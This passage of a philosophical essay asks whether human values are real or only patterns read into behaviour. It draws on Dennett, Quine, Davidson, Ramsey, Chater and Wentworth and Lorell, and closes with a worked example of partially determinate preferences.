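Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, which Turchin also mentions, are better evidence that situations matter. Many people obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. But many of them protested, sweated and trembled while doing it, which is hard to explain unless they cared about not hurting him and the situation outweighed that value.

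### Must a value be written down somewhere?

Turchin claims that human values could exist only if we could pinpoint a region of the brain that contains them as explicit rules. He compares people to artificial neural networks, which reproduce the habits of the texts they are trained on even though no single neuron encodes any of those habits. If people acquire values the same way, he argues, a "rule-like value" is only an approximate description of what many neurons do together.

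He may be right about how people acquire values, but the values could still be real. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a programmer who criticised a rival's chess program because "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark could be true, and useful to an opponent, even if no line of the program contained such a rule, because the tendency would come from many other rules working together. Neuroscientists have likewise found value signals in more than one region of the brain.

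Whether a man values honesty depends on whether something in him regularly influences what he notices, feels and does. An explicit rule would not be enough, because he could have the sentence "always tell the truth" stored word for word in his brain, as he might have it on a note on his fridge, and still lie all day.

### Patterns that support prediction

In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. Suppose a woman makes 1,000 choices, and in 990 of them she takes the option less likely to injure her. A complete list would need 1,000 bits, one for each choice. The description "avoids injury, with ten exceptions" needs about 78 bits to identify the exceptions and a few more to state the rule. If she also made 1,000 choices between tea and coffee that looked like coin tosses, no description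 would be much shorter than the list. By Dennett's standard, her aversion to injury is real, but her drink choices show no preference between tea and coffee.

Dennett's best case for this view involves Martians who can predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They could foresee the movements of his fingers as he orders shares. But they would miss that he could have bought the same shares by phone, by letter or by nodding to a colleague. Someone who knows what he wants can see what these different movements have in common.

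The main objection is that the same behaviour can contain more than one pattern. Dennett accepted this, and thought that two people might attribute different beliefs and desires to someone, that both accounts might work well, and that no deeper fact would make one of them right. Predictive success also doesn't distinguish a person's values from other regularities in her behaviour. "Smokes twenty cigarettes a day" may summarise a man's behaviour very well, even if he wishes it didn't. Dennett worked out what people must believe and want by assuming that they are largely rational, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong described.

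Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which engineers use successfully although nobody can find one by taking an object apart. Kosoy similarly compares values to the sun's centre of mass. In the passage that Turchin and Denkenberger quote, she supports this comparison by arguing that intelligence is a natural concept, because it does so much to shape the physical world, and that values are an essential part of intelligence. She adds that we can imagine aliens who want to build AI that shares their values, so the concept isn't specific to humans. She conjectures that a simple mathematical theory of imperfect rationality defines values well enough for practical purposes. She thinks any remaining ambiguities wouldn't matter much morally.

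Kosoy adds that denying values altogether amounts to nihilism, because it would leave no reason to do anything. This argument is weak, since a depressing belief can still be true, and someone who thinks values are only descriptions will still avoid danger. The conjecture is more interesting, but Kosoy could only speculate about what the theory would look like. The theory would also need normative assumptions, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to imperfectly rational people too. The remaining ambiguities can be large, as they are for the dieter, though an assistant might treat her adequately on any reasonable account of her values.

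### Rival interpretations

Quine thought that some rival interpretations are equally good because no fact makes one right and the others wrong. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist studying an unknown language, whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is present whenever the other is. If the linguist adjusts the translation of enough other words, either meaning will fit everything the speakers would say. Quine's claim goes further than ordinary underdetermination, in which one theory may be true even though the evidence can't show which.

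Donald Davidson applied this idea to beliefs and desires, which an interpreter has to work out together with the meanings of a person's words. A woman who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or she may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas bring on rain and let it through. Davidson held that interpreters must assume that people are mostly consistent and right about obvious things, which rules out the second account. He thought that several good accounts might remain, but he compared their differences to the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

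A method that the philosopher Frank Ramsey devised in 1926 shows why this comparison is attractive. Suppose a woman prefers cake to nothing, but doesn't care whether a coin has to land heads or tails for her to get it. She must think the two results are equally likely. Now suppose she is indifferent between having fruit for certain and tossing the coin for cake or nothing. Fruit must then be halfway between nothing and cake for her. One interpreter might score nothing, fruit and cake as 0, 50 and 100, while another might score them as 32, 122 and 212. The second set is the first converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the interpreters differ only in the scale they use.

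However, two temperature scales always agree about which of two objects is hotter, whereas rival accounts of the dieter disagree about whether she values cake at all. Ramsey's method also requires her choices to be consistent. If her answers depend on the order or wording of the questions, they will produce several sets of scores, and no formula will convert one into another. Davidson's comparison therefore works best when a person's preferences are stable. When they aren't, it is more plausible that there is no fact about which account is right.

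### No hidden depths

The psychologist Nick Chater went further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no hidden beliefs, motives or values beneath their passing thoughts. He begins with the heroine of Tolstoy's novel *Anna Karenina*, who throws herself under a train. Because she is fictional, there is no truth about her motives, including whether she really wanted to die, beyond what the novel determines. Chater thinks real people's motives are similar. If Anna had been real and had survived, he argues, she would have made up an explanation when asked, and a different question might have led her to a different explanation.

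Choice blindness experiments are good evidence for this view. If people had looked up their reasons in a store of values, they should have had more trouble explaining a choice they never made. Chater can also explain why people are not completely erratic. They remember how they thought and acted before and use those memories as precedents, much as judges use earlier cases.

But a large stock of precedents is a kind of depth, because it persists when nobody is thinking about it. Some preferences don't need a precedent. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported an experiment in which rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and came to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deprive the rats of salt for the first time in their lives. The rats immediately approached the lever and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt in their new condition.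 They had no precedent for wanting salt and no way to explain why they wanted it. Chater's account is more convincing about the reasons people give than about what their bodies need.

### Discovering a value or acquiring one

John Wentworth and David Lorell also use a fictional character, but to defend values. They noticed that people often talk as if they were learning about their own values, as when someone says he thought he wanted something until he tried it. They propose that the brain treats feelings of reward as evidence about the person's values. Suppose a man enjoys a dish, then learns that it contains ant larvae and feels disgusted. He may decide that the disgust is only a built-in reaction to insects and not count it as evidence about his values.

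In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell explain what this evidence is about. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can learn about him, predict what he will do and be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell call him "a thing" because the books and films are easier to summarise if they all depict the same boy. A person's values are similarly a thing to the extent that her rewards are easier to summarise as products of one consistent valuation. This is Dennett's standard, applied to rewards instead of behaviour. They acknowledge that their view includes an empirical claim, which would be false if people's rewards had no such summary.

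Some readers objected that people don't discover their values in this way. They argued that a man who is disappointed by something he tries learns about that thing, not about himself. If he loved something at 15 and is bored by it at 40, his values have simply changed, as wine changes when it matures.

Wentworth and Lorell try to distinguish a change in someone's values from a change in her beliefs about them. They say that a woman's values have changed if her rewards change for a long time, as they may when she ages or has a child. But suppose she thinks she values power, then feels squeamish when she has a chance to gain it by hurting others. If she would always have felt squeamish, only her beliefs about her values have changed.

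A numerical example shows when this distinction works. Suppose a researcher records a rat's reaction to salt every day for 100 days, and the rat dislikes salt except during one spell when its body is short of it. One summary is that the rat's values changed twice. Specifying when they changed takes about 12 bits, because there are 4,950 ways to choose two days out of 100. Another summary is that the rat always valued having the right amount of salt in its body. If stating that rule takes 15 bits, the two summaries are about equally short. But if there were five such spells, the first summary would need about 44 bits to specify ten days, while the second would still need only 15, so the constant value would be a much better summary.

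People go through many of the most important changes only once. A teenager who despises family life may come to love it at 35. We might never be able to tell from her rewards alone whether she had valued it all along without knowing it or had acquired a new value.

Wentworth and Lorell have a similar difficulty with misleading rewards. If half of a television picture turns blue, viewers will blame the television, and Wentworth and Lorell think people should likewise treat the rush from a drug as a fault in the signal. One reader replied that someone could just as well count the rush as part of her values, and that no evidence could settle the matter. Wentworth answered that some uncertainty is normal, since we would be slightly uncertain about a gas's temperature even if we knew the velocity of every particle in it. But that uncertainty is tiny, whereas the two accounts of the drug give opposite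 answers about whether taking it serves the person's values. Kosoy's and Davidson's comparisons with physics have the same weakness.

### Partial determinacy

A person's values may be partly determinate. Some comparisons between options would then have a definite answer that doesn't depend on who asks or how, while others would have none. Similarly, the Harry Potter books establish that Harry has a scar but leave his blood group open. It may therefore be a mistake to ask whether all of a person's values are real.

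One reader answered Turchin's essay with a list of easy cases. He said that at almost any moment he doesn't want a sudden injury, an accusation that would make all his peers hate him, or the death of someone he loves. Turchin replied that it is hard to make a complete and safe list of such preferences. Both can be right, since an incomplete list may still be correct.

Suppose a woman cares about getting things done and about comfort. Every reasonable way of studying her gives getting things done a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 and comfort the rest, but the exact weights depend on the method and the wording. The table uses invented scores to compare two possible changes to her life. In the first, she breaks her arm and gets nothing in return. In the second, a new treatment permanently ends her need for sleep, which gives her more time but takes away her dreams and lazy mornings. She has never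 faced a choice like the second. A positive total means she prefers the change to staying as she is.

| Change | Effect on getting things done | Effect on comfort | Total if the first weight is 0.3 | Total if the first weight is 0.7 | Does she prefer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broken arm | −8 | −10 | −9.4 | −8.6 | No |
| The treatment | +6 | −6 | −2.4 | +2.4 | No definite answer |
| The treatment and a small gift worth 0.5 | +6 | −6 | −1.9 | +2.9 | No definite answer |

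The woman clearly prefers not to break her arm, because every reasonable method gives that answer, so a theory is right to include this preference and wrong to deny it. But there is no definite answer about whether she prefers the treatment, so a theory that claims she does is mistaken, as is one that claims the opposite. Two incompatible theories could therefore agree about all her definite preferences and conflict only on questions that have no definite answer.

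The last row shows that having no answer is different from a tie. If the treatment and her present life were exactly equal in value to her, adding a small gift would make the treatment better. Here it doesn't, because the gift is small compared with the difference between the methods. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

The treatment is an open case because the things the woman already cares about support both options and don't determine how to weigh them. Novelty alone doesn't make a case open, since she has never had to choose whether to take a drink that would blind her, yet the answer is obvious. If she thinks about the treatment and accepts it, she may construct a lasting preference, and the comparison would then have a definite answer.

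This account still needs a normative assumption about which methods are reasonable. If we allowed Armstrong's reversed interpretation, in which the woman longs to break her arm but fails at everything she tries, there would be no definite answer even to whether she wants to be injured. The modest assumption that people's actions usually serve their values is enough to exclude that interpretation, but it can't settle harder cases such as the dieter's cake.

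Theorists can also disagree about how much of a person's values is determinate. If we rejected every method that gives a weight above 0.45 to getting things done, the woman would definitely prefer to refuse the treatment, even with the gift. No change in the weights would affect the answer about her arm. Some people, such as boxers, accept injuries for a purpose, but she would get nothing in return for hers.

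Nobody knows what share of an ordinary person's comparisons are as clear as the one about the broken arm. Psychologists could begin to find out by asking the same people the same questions in different orders and wordings, and checking the answers against those people's choices, feelings and later regrets.
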